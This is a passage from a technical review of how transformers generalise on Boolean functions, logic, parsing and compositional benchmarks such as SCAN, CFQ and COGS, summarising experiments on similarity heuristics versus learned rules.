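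Networks with random weights are also an imperfect guide to what networks can learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a randomly chosen transformer almost certainly fails to compute any sparse parity on sufficiently long strings, even when the task is just to return the first bit. Yet transformers reliably learn to return the first bit at moderate lengths. For language models, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity, partly because the first and last tokens consistently have the most influence.

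A bias towards smooth functions can hurt transformers even on functions they otherwise learn. Wrong labels did little damage in the experiments on sparse parity, but *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that errors in the input bits prevent transformers from learning some Boolean functions, and attributes this to the same bias.

### Finding the function from examples in a prompt

In all of these experiments, a network learned one function by adjusting its weights. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to work out a new function from each prompt. Each prompt contained about 70 to 140 bit strings with their answers, and the model had to give the answer for one more string.

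The transformers reached 100% on functions such as "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1", where copying the answer of the most similar string would have scored 81%. On the majority function they scored 91.5%, while copying would have scored 68%. They had therefore learned something better than matching similar examples.

Transformers scored near chance on parities, but matching similar examples does not explain this failure. When the answer depended on two of ten bits, copying the answer from the most similar example would have been right 82% of the time, because flipping any of the other eight bits does not change the answer. The transformers scored only 54%. An ordinary feed-forward network trained on just the examples in one prompt reached 100%, so the prompt contained enough information. Transformers did learn sparse parities when each prompt began with a few examples chosen to identify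 the function uniquely.

The same study gives direct evidence of similarity matching in a language model. The researchers froze the weights of GPT-2 and trained only new input and output layers, on a task where the correct answer was defined as the answer of the most similar earlier string. GPT-2 became almost perfect at the task, and some of its attention heads focused on the answer of the nearest earlier string. A frozen network with random weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have acquired the mechanism from ordinary text. This shows that GPT-2 can match by similarity, but not that language models do so for arithmetic or logic.

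### What written steps change

Parity becomes much easier if a model writes down the running parity after each bit. Each new value then depends only on the previous value and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way, sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

György and colleagues made a similar change to Zhang's logic problems by writing out the steps of forward chaining. A small transformer trained on rule-priority problems in this form scored 100% on new rule-priority problems and 99.9% on label-priority ones, far better than the same type of model trained without the steps. The number of rules still predicted the final answer in the training data, so such clues don't inevitably make a model fail as BERT did, and they matter much less when the model has to learn only one step at a time.

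*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder problem, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, such as "a or not b or c". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. One way to solve it is to guess a variable's value, work out what follows, and go back to change a guess when a clause fails. For example, if a and b are true, the clause "not a or not b or c" can hold only if c is true.

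Pan and colleagues built by hand a seven-layer transformer that writes out this search. It correctly classified every test formula, each of which had 4 to 20 variables. A formula with 20 variables could require about 42 million tokens in the worst case, but the test formulas took fewer than 500.

They also trained transformers on 500,000 written solutions, using formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. Some test formulas came in matched pairs, in which changing a single item in one clause made a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, leaving almost no statistical clues to the answer. The models still classified more than 99% of these formulas correctly, even when trained on other types of formula. Every written step was correct in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the data, so some correct answers followed a faulty search.

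Accuracy fell sharply when the formulas had more variables than those in training. Part of the reason may be that a transformer of fixed size cannot carry out this search exactly on formulas of unlimited size. Even the hand-built transformer needs more parameters as the number of variables grows. But it handled formulas with up to 20 variables using one set of weights, so the trained models had not learned as general a procedure as a transformer can run.

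### New combinations and new names

A model may also fail when familiar operators appear in a new combination. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small transformers to find values that make a formula true, without writing out steps. The transformers solved 94% of new formulas of the same kind. They then removed one combination at a time from the training data, such as "not" directly in front of "or", and trained transformers again. They replaced most of the removed formulas with logically equivalent ones, so the training data covered the same meanings.

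The models did well on four of the seven missing combinations. For example, they could handle "not b" after seeing "not" only with the other four variables. But they failed when "not" came before an operator they had never seen it with, whether that was "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true). Asked to satisfy "not (a exclusive-or b)", a model made a true and b false, which is correct only without the "not". It had seen "not" before the other operators, so it had apparently learned negation separately for each one.

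Unfamiliar names cause a different problem, as Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found with Zhang's type of logic problem. Their models wrote out forward chaining but struggled when the statements had names that never occurred in training. With a common training method, each step multiplies the distance between the output vectors of two unused names by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p,

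where η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, r is the maximum length of the vectors that the network compares with the names, and p is the highest probability it gives to an unused name. As the network learns never to produce these names, p approaches zero and the factor falls below 1. The vectors then become almost identical, and the model can hardly tell "if U1 then U2" from "if U1 then U1".

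Such a model could fail on new names even if it had learned the right steps. Lazić and colleagues got transformers to generalise to new names by adding a mechanism for copying tokens from the input, training on a wide variety of names, and either freezing the names' vectors or resetting them regularly.

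## What do transformers learn when a task requires parsing?

To evaluate "not (a exclusive-or b)", one first has to see that "not" applies to everything inside the brackets. Parsing means recovering such nested structure from a flat string of symbols. In the string ([]()), for example, a parser has to match each closing bracket to its opening one. English sentences are also nested, but without written brackets. In "The dog that can swim has eaten", the words "that can swim" form a unit inside the subject. To turn the sentence into a question, English speakers move "has" to the front rather than "can", even though "can" comes first.

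Linguists and computer scientists describe such structure with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. Parsing a string means finding which rules produced it. Semantic parsing, which benchmarks such as COGS and CFQ test, translates a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning.

### Stacks and counters

The standard algorithm for checking brackets uses a stack, a list where items are added and removed only at the end. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the last item and checks that the two brackets are the same type. The string is correct if every check succeeds and the stack is empty at the end.

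This algorithm takes one step per symbol, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. But a network can do much of the same work by counting. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, the sum of the first i values is the depth dᵢ, the number of brackets still open. With only one type of bracket, a string is correct exactly when the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. An attention layer can find the depth at every position at once, because an equally weighted average of the first i values is dᵢ/i.

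Counting alone fails when there are several types of bracket. Even separate counts for round and square brackets would accept ([)], but a stack rejects it at the third symbol because the last bracket opened was square. A closing bracket pairs with the latest opening bracket at the same depth, so a transformer can solve this problem by using another layer to look up that bracket and compare the types.

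In principle, a few layers can give the same answers as a stack. But in long strings the depth is hard to read from the average, because after 1,000 symbols one extra level changes it by only 0.001. A network trained on at most ten levels of brackets can also fit its data with a method that fails at the eleventh.

### Votes for closing parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can miscount brackets even when there are four or fewer. It tested seven older models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on completing lines of Python such as "print(str(str(250", which needs three closing parentheses. The models have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so they had to produce the right token in one forward pass.

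| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

To find the cause, the researchers checked which of the four tokens each attention head and neuron favoured. They considered a component accurate for a given number of parentheses if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were accurate for one of the four numbers, 6 for two, and one for all four. That head was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%.

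Neurons are more limited, because each one can only add or subtract a fixed vector. One neuron in CodeLlama promotes a single parenthesis when it subtracts its vector, and both three and four parentheses when it adds it, so its output doesn't distinguish three from four. The model's answer combines many such unreliable contributions, much like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic.

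If less reliable components outweigh more reliable ones, strengthening the more reliable ones should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many of the four cases they handled and how well, then multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads strengthened, every model came close to 100% on all four cases, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Strengthening 20 heads hardly changed CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores on writing short programs, and raised Llama 2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

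The researchers conclude that the models fail because faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. The repair shows that the models had the information they needed, but it is weaker evidence that they had a sound procedure. A component counted as sound if it was accurate for just two of the four numbers, and no head in GPT-2 XL was accurate for all four. Strengthening partly reliable heads may simply have rebalanced the heads' contributions to the answer. The researchers chose the heads using the same kind of line as in the test, and they acknowledge that their artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. The same method raised Pythia's multiplication score from 14% to 35%, but Llama3-8B's addition score only from 82% to 84%.

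### Two rules that fit the same questions

With parentheses, there is only one sensible rule to learn, but with English questions, researchers can test which of two rules a network learns. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements like "The dog has eaten" and "The dog has seen the cat that can swim" into questions. In each statement, "has" is both the main auxiliary (the helping verb of the main clause) and the first auxiliary, so the data fit both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary".

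The researchers then tested the networks on sentences like "The dog that can swim has eaten", where the two rules give different questions. In training, the networks had seen sentences of this form only in a copying task. As with the network that Marcus trained to copy numbers ending in 0, the training data did not show which rule was right.

McCoy and colleagues tested recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, rather than transformers. The results depended on details of the networks' design and even on their random starting weights. For one design, the share of questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across runs.

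In a second task, the networks had to change verbs from the past to the present tense. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the right answer is "swims", but nearly all the networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun, which gives "swim". Only a network built around the correct parse tree of each sentence followed the structural rule on both tasks, with typical scores of 99% and 94%. Marking the parse with brackets in the text was not enough. However, an ordinary recurrent network could learn the structural rule, even though it did not prefer it. It got 100% of the questions right when its training data included examples that ruled out moving the first auxiliary.

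### A late switch to the structural rule

Two later studies found that transformers also tended to move the first auxiliary. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute this largely to those studies stopping training too early, once accuracy on familiar types of sentence no longer improved. When Murty and colleagues trained for longer, average accuracy on the unfamiliar type rose from under 40% to between 80% and 90% for questions, and from under 50% to about 80% for verbs. Most runs with an intermediate number of layers succeeded, while very shallow and very deep transformers usually failed.

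The same late improvement occurred on a task with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers had to choose the right type of closing bracket in strings whose pattern of opening and closing never occurred in training. To do this, a network must identify the most recent bracket that is still open, which it can't do just by counting open brackets. No test string had more than ten levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on deeper nesting.

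Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's computation on the English sentences resembled one that combines words in the order given by a tree. The trees that fitted best became similar to the correct parse trees in all the networks, including those that got the unfamiliar sentences wrong. A network's computation can therefore roughly match the correct parse tree even when the network follows the wrong rule.

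### Training objectives and clearer examples

The training objective also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on tasks that included turning statements into questions in English and German. In standard language modelling, a transformer learns to predict every word of the statement and the question. Other objectives trained it to predict only the question, for example, or only the auxiliary.

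Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on familiar types of sentence, but only those trained by language modelling consistently did well on unfamiliar ones. Their average for English questions was still only about 75%, because some runs were perfect and others were not. One suggested explanation for the advantage of language modelling is that knowing how words form phrases helps a network predict the whole sentence, while the rule of moving the first auxiliary helps it predict only one word. However, on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, networks trained to predict only the output did as well as those trained by language modelling in some settings.

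Both rules could exist in the same network. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it chose the main auxiliary in only 30% of the test questions, and looked for attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set raised this share to 100%, and switching off another reduced it to 0%. In both cases, the network had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. They also found both kinds of set late in training, when the whole network mostly followed the structural rule.

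The search for the set of heads that gave 100% accuracy used 100 of the unfamiliar sentences, which helped it find the structural rule. But the same searches failed in untrained networks, which suggests that the searches did not create the rules. They also failed in transformers with only one head per layer, yet these transformers still chose the main auxiliary about 70% of the time, so competition between two sets of heads does not explain every success.

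The competition disappeared when the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the structural rule to the original 100,000. The transformers then generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and the researchers found no set of heads that moved the first auxiliary, even after an extensive search.

### Word overlap in sentence inference

Ambiguous data caused a similar failure in models trained on ordinary sentences. In 2019, McCoy, Linzen and Ellie Pavlick published HANS, a test of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data for this task, a sentence whose words all appear in another generally follows from it. HANS includes many pairs where it doesn't, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", which does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".

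BERT and other models of the time did well on standard tests but usually answered that the second sentence followed from the first even when it did not. They relied on a similarity heuristic that compares the words in the two sentences and largely ignores how they fit together. Later models with more pretraining make this mistake much less often, so the result describes an early generation of models, not a fixed limit of transformers.

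### German articles

Models that nearly always write grammatical sentences may still not represent grammar as a set of general rules. The German word for "the" depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

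In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used the fact that the same article appears in several cells of this table. They found a change to a model's weights that would make it prefer "die" to "der" for masculine nominative nouns, applied a small version of it, and looked at its effect on the other cells. If the model uses gender and case, the change should stay in that cell or spread along its row or column. If the model's choice is tied to the word "der" itself, the change should also affect "der" before feminine dative and genitive nouns.

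The six models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters, showed a mix of both patterns. The effects often spread to unrelated uses of the same article, though less in the largest model. The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most for each change. When two changes swapped the same pair of articles in different grammatical settings, the highest overlap averaged between 75% and 90%, depending on the pair. When the changes involved different articles, it averaged 39%.

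Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. Some memory is unavoidable, because the rule for German articles is a table with twelve cells. The overlap in weights is weak evidence against a rule, because a model that looked up gender and case perfectly could still use the same weights to produce "der" in every cell where it appears. The spread to unrelated cells is more informative, because the researchers had designed their method not to affect them. But most of the changes in probability were below one percentage point, since larger interventions could have damaged the models.

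### A parser learned from examples

Transformers trained on artificial grammars provide better evidence of real parsing. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models of GPT-2's size on strings from grammars with seven levels. Starting from a single symbol, the grammar replaces every symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, and it does this six times, so a string can have up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols. In the hardest grammars, each level has only three different symbols, so the same short sequence can come from several symbols in the level above, and a model needs the wider context to tell which one.

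The textbook method for such grammars is dynamic programming, applied here to longer and longer stretches of the string. Let D(i, j, a) be true if the symbols from position i+1 to position j could have come from the symbol a. If the grammar has a rule that replaces a with b and c, then D(i, j, a) is true whenever some position k between i and j satisfies

D(i, k, b) and D(k, j, c).

In other words, a stretch can be an *a* if it splits into a *b* followed by a *c*.

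The models learned to continue unfamiliar strings correctly most of the time. They can't have memorised the language, because the hardest grammar probably produces more than 10⁸⁰ different strings. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a linear formula to read the parse tree from the vectors in the last layer. For the hardest grammar, it identified the symbols at every level with at least about 93% accuracy in models with modern position encodings, compared with 45% to 71% in an untrained network.

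The models stored information about each phrase near the phrase's last symbol. Attention from the end of one phrase also tended to go to the end of the adjacent phrase, which is the position a dynamic-programming parser would need to read to join the two. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different type of transformer. That model approximated the exact method for data generated by a tree, and it learned relationships between nearby symbols before more distant ones.

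This resemblance does not prove that the models use dynamic programming. The linear formula can recover the parse tree from the vectors, but that doesn't show that the model uses the tree to choose the next symbol. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a version whose attention took fixed averages over earlier symbols, so it could not focus on the ends of phrases. It still learned the grammars well and did better than the original GPT-2 design, though not as well as the best versions. Attention to the ends of phrases may therefore contribute less than the resemblance suggests.

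### Does the parser work at greater depths?

Every string from Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars has the same number of levels, so their experiments can't show whether the learned parser would handle more. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer can parse such grammars by using successive layers for successive levels. The number of layers in their construction grows in proportion to the number of levels, so a transformer built this way for seven levels would have no layers left for an eighth. Other methods may need fewer layers, as the bracket-counting example shows. Nandakumar and colleagues leave out recursive grammars, in which a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind without limit, and argue that people rarely nest sentences very deeply.

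*Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) tested recursion directly by training small transformers on nested parentheses and giving them two kinds of unusually long input. One repeated a shallow group such as "(a)" many times, and the other opened more and more parentheses without closing them. The models' predictions stayed accurate as the shallow inputs got longer but became worse as the nesting got deeper. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every test, so a model did not need to count the open parentheses to get them right. Deep nesting was rare in the training data, and the models had not learned that the same rule applied there. Schulz and colleagues suspect that even a two-layer transformer could handle very deep nesting with the right weights, but that training does not find them.

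They saw a similar pattern in a few trials with GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model that answers without lengthy reasoning. It solved all five long arithmetic expressions with little nesting but only two of five with seven levels of nesting, even though the shallow ones had more terms. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, solved all of them in three to four minutes each. The researchers note that it may have used a calculator or written a program, so its success does not show that it parsed the expressions itself.

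## Does reliance on similarity explain failures of systematic generalisation?

Since 2017, researchers have tested systematic generalisation mainly with small artificial datasets, leaving certain combinations of familiar parts out of the training data and testing networks on them. Early networks did badly, and reliance on similarity is an obvious explanation. If this explanation is correct, accuracy should fall as the test combinations become less like those in training. New words in familiar structures should be easier than new structures, and more varied training examples should help more than a larger model.

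### Four tests of new combinations

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. In the best-known version, "jump" appears in the training data only as a one-word command, while other actions also appear in many longer commands, such as "run twice". The network is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks rather than transformers, and the best of them got 1.2% of these commands right.

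*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) presented CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. A network has to translate each question into a database query. For example, it might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then have to translate "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) pairs English sentences with logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and x₁ is the one who smiles. A network might be trained on sentences that use "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then tested on "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

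SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS, has 17 categories of unfamiliar structure. One category includes sentences like "A cake that Liam found was investigated by the cat". In training, clauses like "that Liam found" describe only nouns after the main verb. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists the original SLOG results next to those of a new system.

The table shows how well transformers performed when trained from scratch on each dataset. The SCAN figures come from Keysers and colleagues, who made the test combinations as different as possible from those in training.

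| Test | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100% | 1.1% |
| CFQ | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| COGS | 96% | 35% |
| SLOG | – | 27.1% |

The SCAN and CFQ scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples in which each command is broken into simpler ones, and it solved at least 99% of SCAN on every split of the data. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues reached about 95% on the hardest versions of CFQ with a similar method. Both methods show the model how to divide a sentence, so these results are weaker evidence that it would find the right parts by itself.

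Recent evidence on SLOG is more limited. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports a score of 90.7% for a system that uses hand-written grammar rules to combine phrases. The transformers in the comparison are T5 and LLaMA, older models from Google and Meta that scored about 40% in 2023, so the results are little guide to how current models would do.

### Accuracy and compound divergence

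Keysers and colleagues generated CFQ from a set of basic rules, which they call atoms. Combinations of atoms are compounds. The researchers divided the questions so that each atom was about equally common in the training and test sets, while the compounds differed. They measured the difference as

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9,

where pₖ is the share of compound k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. This compound divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compounds in common. The small exponent on pₖ means that what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all. A compound with a 10% share of the test set adds 0.1 to the sum if it has the same share of the training set. It still adds 0.079 if its share of the training set is only 1%, but it adds nothing if it never occurs there.

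The researchers then split the data in many ways, with divergences from zero to the highest they could reach, and trained new networks on each split. Accuracy fell as divergence rose. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then dropped. On CFQ, divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, whereas differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11% to 22%.

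This is stronger evidence than the link that Dziri and colleagues found between familiar subgraphs and correct answers, because Keysers and colleagues set the divergence themselves. The result is hard to reconcile with the networks having learned the exact rules, since the atoms were equally familiar throughout. But it doesn't show that the networks compared questions with stored examples, because divergence measures how unfamiliar the combinations are, and a learner could have trouble with those for several reasons. According to *-CFQ* (2020), accuracy also falls with divergence for networks designed to generalise to new combinations.

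The errors also do not show whether reliance on similarity caused the failures. The most common error was leaving out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" The network may have produced a query more like those in its training data, or it may have failed to retain a word.

### New words and new structures

On COGS, the transformer failed almost completely on every kind of new structure. In training, phrases like "on the table" described only objects, and the transformer never succeeded when they described the subject. It did better with new words in familiar structures, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares to filling in fixed templates. For example, it got 99% right when interpreting passive uses of verbs it had seen only in the active.

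However, some new words were as hard as new structures. The transformer scored 87% on nouns it had seen only as objects and had to interpret as subjects, but 31% in the opposite direction. It scored 0% on names it had seen only as isolated words in training. The second prediction therefore holds on average, but the difference between words and structures leaves much of the variation unexplained.

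SCAN is a clearer example of reliance on similarity. Lake and Baroni compared their network's vectors for different commands, using a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", but the nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not learned to treat "jump" like the other actions, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not help with "jump twice".

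The command "turn left" also occurred only by itself in training, yet the best network correctly executed 90.3% of the longer commands containing it. The difference is that the network had seen the action LTURN in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left".

A single isolated command may be too little evidence that "jump" works like "run", so Lake and Baroni added longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Someone who knew what "twice" and "and" mean would not need 32 examples to learn how to use one new verb.

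Failure on new structures is harder to interpret, as Wei's system without hand-written rules shows. The system encodes the words with a transformer, then repeatedly applies one small learned network to each word and its neighbours. It was perfect on nesting up to 12 levels deep, where T5 and LLaMA mostly failed, but it scored 0% on sentences where a phrase like "on the table" describes the subject. When Wei sorted the sentences in two of the mixed categories by grammatical structure, the system got each structure either always right or always wrong.

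Wei attributes the failures to combinations missing from the training data, such as a modifier to the left of the main verb. The system seems to have learned rules that are exact but too narrow. Its accuracy does not decline gradually as sentences become less familiar, as it probably would if the system relied on overall resemblance. A complete failure on a new structure is therefore weak evidence of a similarity heuristic.

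### More examples or a larger model?

On COGS, adding examples helped more than adding parameters. When Kim and Linzen increased the transformer from 9.5 million to 45 million parameters, its average score fell from 35% to 20%, although the results varied widely between runs. When they gave the original transformer 100 training examples of each test word instead of one, its score rose to 63%. The extra examples covered only new words, not new structures.

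Increasing model size has had mixed results. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments in which larger pretrained models generally did no better, or did worse, after fine-tuning on sentences and their formal meanings. Performance improved with size when the models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better. In *COGITAO* (2025), which used visual puzzles, increasing transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters did not significantly improve their performance on new combinations.

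Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found, however, that increasing a network's size can improve systematic generalisation. They built families of tasks in which each task combines a few modules from a larger set, and trained ordinary feed-forward networks on some of the combinations. When training included enough combinations, larger networks did better on the combinations left out of training. The number of tasks needed for training grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Transformers needed even less data than feed-forward networks.

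The researchers also proved that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas storing every combination separately would take exponentially more. The proof doesn't show that training will find this efficient solution. In the experiments, networks generalised worse when some modules were rare or when one group of modules never appeared with the others.

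Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data or the size of the model. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that more varied combinations improved generalisation in vision models, but more data alone did not. The importance of variety also fits Chang and colleagues' finding that a 20-fold increase in model size hardly reduced the number of examples a transformer needed.

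The benefit of variety does little to show whether networks rely on similarity or rules, though, because a learner that looks for rules also needs varied examples to rule out the wrong ones. The effect of network size is more informative. A larger network has more room to memorise, but if networks could only memorise combinations, the larger ones in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments should not have done better on combinations they had never seen.

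### Similarity as a formula

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what a learner can do if it relies entirely on a fixed measure of similarity. They studied kernel models, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, as do the learners in Bengio and colleagues' theorem about parity. In their theory, the similarity K between two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share.

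Suppose that the inputs are pairs of bits and that K counts the bits two inputs have in common. The training data contains three of the four possible pairs, with these answers:

| Input | Answer | Weight aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these weights, the model fits all three examples. The remaining input, (1, 1), has no bits in common with the first example and one in common with each of the others. The prediction is therefore (−1×0) + (1×1) + (1×1) = 2. For any three training answers, this kind of similarity gives

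f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The prediction is right if the task is to add the two bits, but wrong if the task is exclusive-or, where (1, 1) should give 0. The two tasks have the same answers for the three training examples, so no learner, however good, could tell from them which task it was facing. This case only shows which answer similarity favours.

The limit matters more when the training data does determine the answer. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. The learner sees enough pairs labelled "same" or "different" to work out the groups, but never sees the pairs AC, DF, AF or DC. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that a kernel model can only score an unseen pair by adding a value for the first item to a value for the second. AC and DF should get high scores, and AF and DC should get low ones. But the scores of AC and DF have the same total as those of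 AF and DC, because the same four values go into both totals. The model must therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong.

Kernel models can also make mistakes on tasks they could in principle solve. If an exact match in the two-bit example counts as 3 instead of 2, the model still fits the training data, but its prediction for (1, 1) falls from 2 to about 0.86, even when the task is addition. Part of each answer now depends on the exact combination of bits, and this part does not carry over to new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

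### Do transformers behave like kernel models?

The theory applies directly only to networks whose internal vectors hardly change during training. This is approximately true of some very wide networks and some fine-tuning, but not of transformers in general. To test whether the theory is useful beyond those cases, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained several types of image-processing network, including Vision Transformers, on combinations of pictures.

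In one task, each picture stood for a number and the networks had to add the numbers. For new combinations, their answers were too close to zero, as the theory predicts, and the error shrank when the training data included more combinations. In another task, one picture indicated which of two others determined the answer. When the training data left out so many combinations that the networks could predict two thirds of the answers from this first picture alone, they did worse than chance on the missing combinations, apparently because they had learned to use that shortcut.

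These results show that the theory can predict some mistakes of trained networks. They do not show that such networks can only add up values, because adding up values is enough to solve both tasks. Chang and colleagues' transformers learned to combine two random tables, which generally cannot be done by adding separate values. Some of Gray's transformers recovered a missing parity case that a network relying on similarity would get wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld also did not test language models. Their theory therefore describes what networks tend to do better than it describes what transformers can learn.

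### When a cue conflicts with the rule

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tested whether T5 would follow an abstract rule or an easier cue. They fine-tuned it on strings made from two separate sets of letters. In one task, T5 had to say whether a string was a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. In another, it had to say whether any letter occurred more than once. When they fine-tuned it on one set of letters and tested it on the other, it got at least 88% right on every task.

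The researchers then made the letters predict the answer. In training, for example, all palindromes used letters from one set and all other strings used letters from the other. In the test, they swapped the two sets. T5's accuracy fell to between 0% and 10% on the tasks with yes-or-no answers. Guessing would have given about 50%, so T5 was relying on the letters. It had done well on unfamiliar letters when there was no such cue, so this result doesn't show that it was unable to learn the rule. Both the rule and the cue fitted the training data perfectly, as in Marcus's experiment with numbers ending in 0.

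T5 still relied on the set of letters as a cue even when that cue gave the wrong answer for 10% of the training strings. It scored about 90% on palindromes but never more than 30% on repeated letters. Detecting repeated letters may be harder because the two copies can be anywhere in the string, whereas a palindrome test always compares the same pairs of positions.

T5 relied less on the cue when it had to write out a string. In a task that required copying some strings and reversing others, it got 72% to 75% right after the researchers swapped the letters, even without counterexamples in training. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that when the model writes out a string, it can use its input and output as a memory and handle one letter at a time, whereas for a yes-or-no answer it has to make all the comparisons at once.

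### Length, position and notation

Some failures have causes other than the lack of similar examples. In one SCAN experiment, Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When they told it how many actions to produce, it got 60.2% right, so about half of the missing accuracy came from stopping at the wrong point. Even when the network was given the correct length, its accuracy fell from 96% for 24 actions to 23% for 48.

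Stopping too early also accounted for 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting in COGS, across the three types of network that Kim and Linzen tested. The transformer had trouble with long answers even when the structure was familiar, getting only 13% right on ordinary test sentences with answers longer than 95 tokens. Its failure on deeply nested sentences, which have long answers, is therefore poor evidence about whether it had learned the rule for nesting.

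Training details also affect systematic generalisation. In 2021, Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% without adding examples, by changing how the network encoded positions, how they scaled its word vectors and when they stopped training. Ordinary test scores hardly differed between the versions, so researchers who chose a network by those scores could easily have missed the better one. With a different position encoding, a transformer also got every long command in SCAN right once the training data included answers of up to 26 actions.

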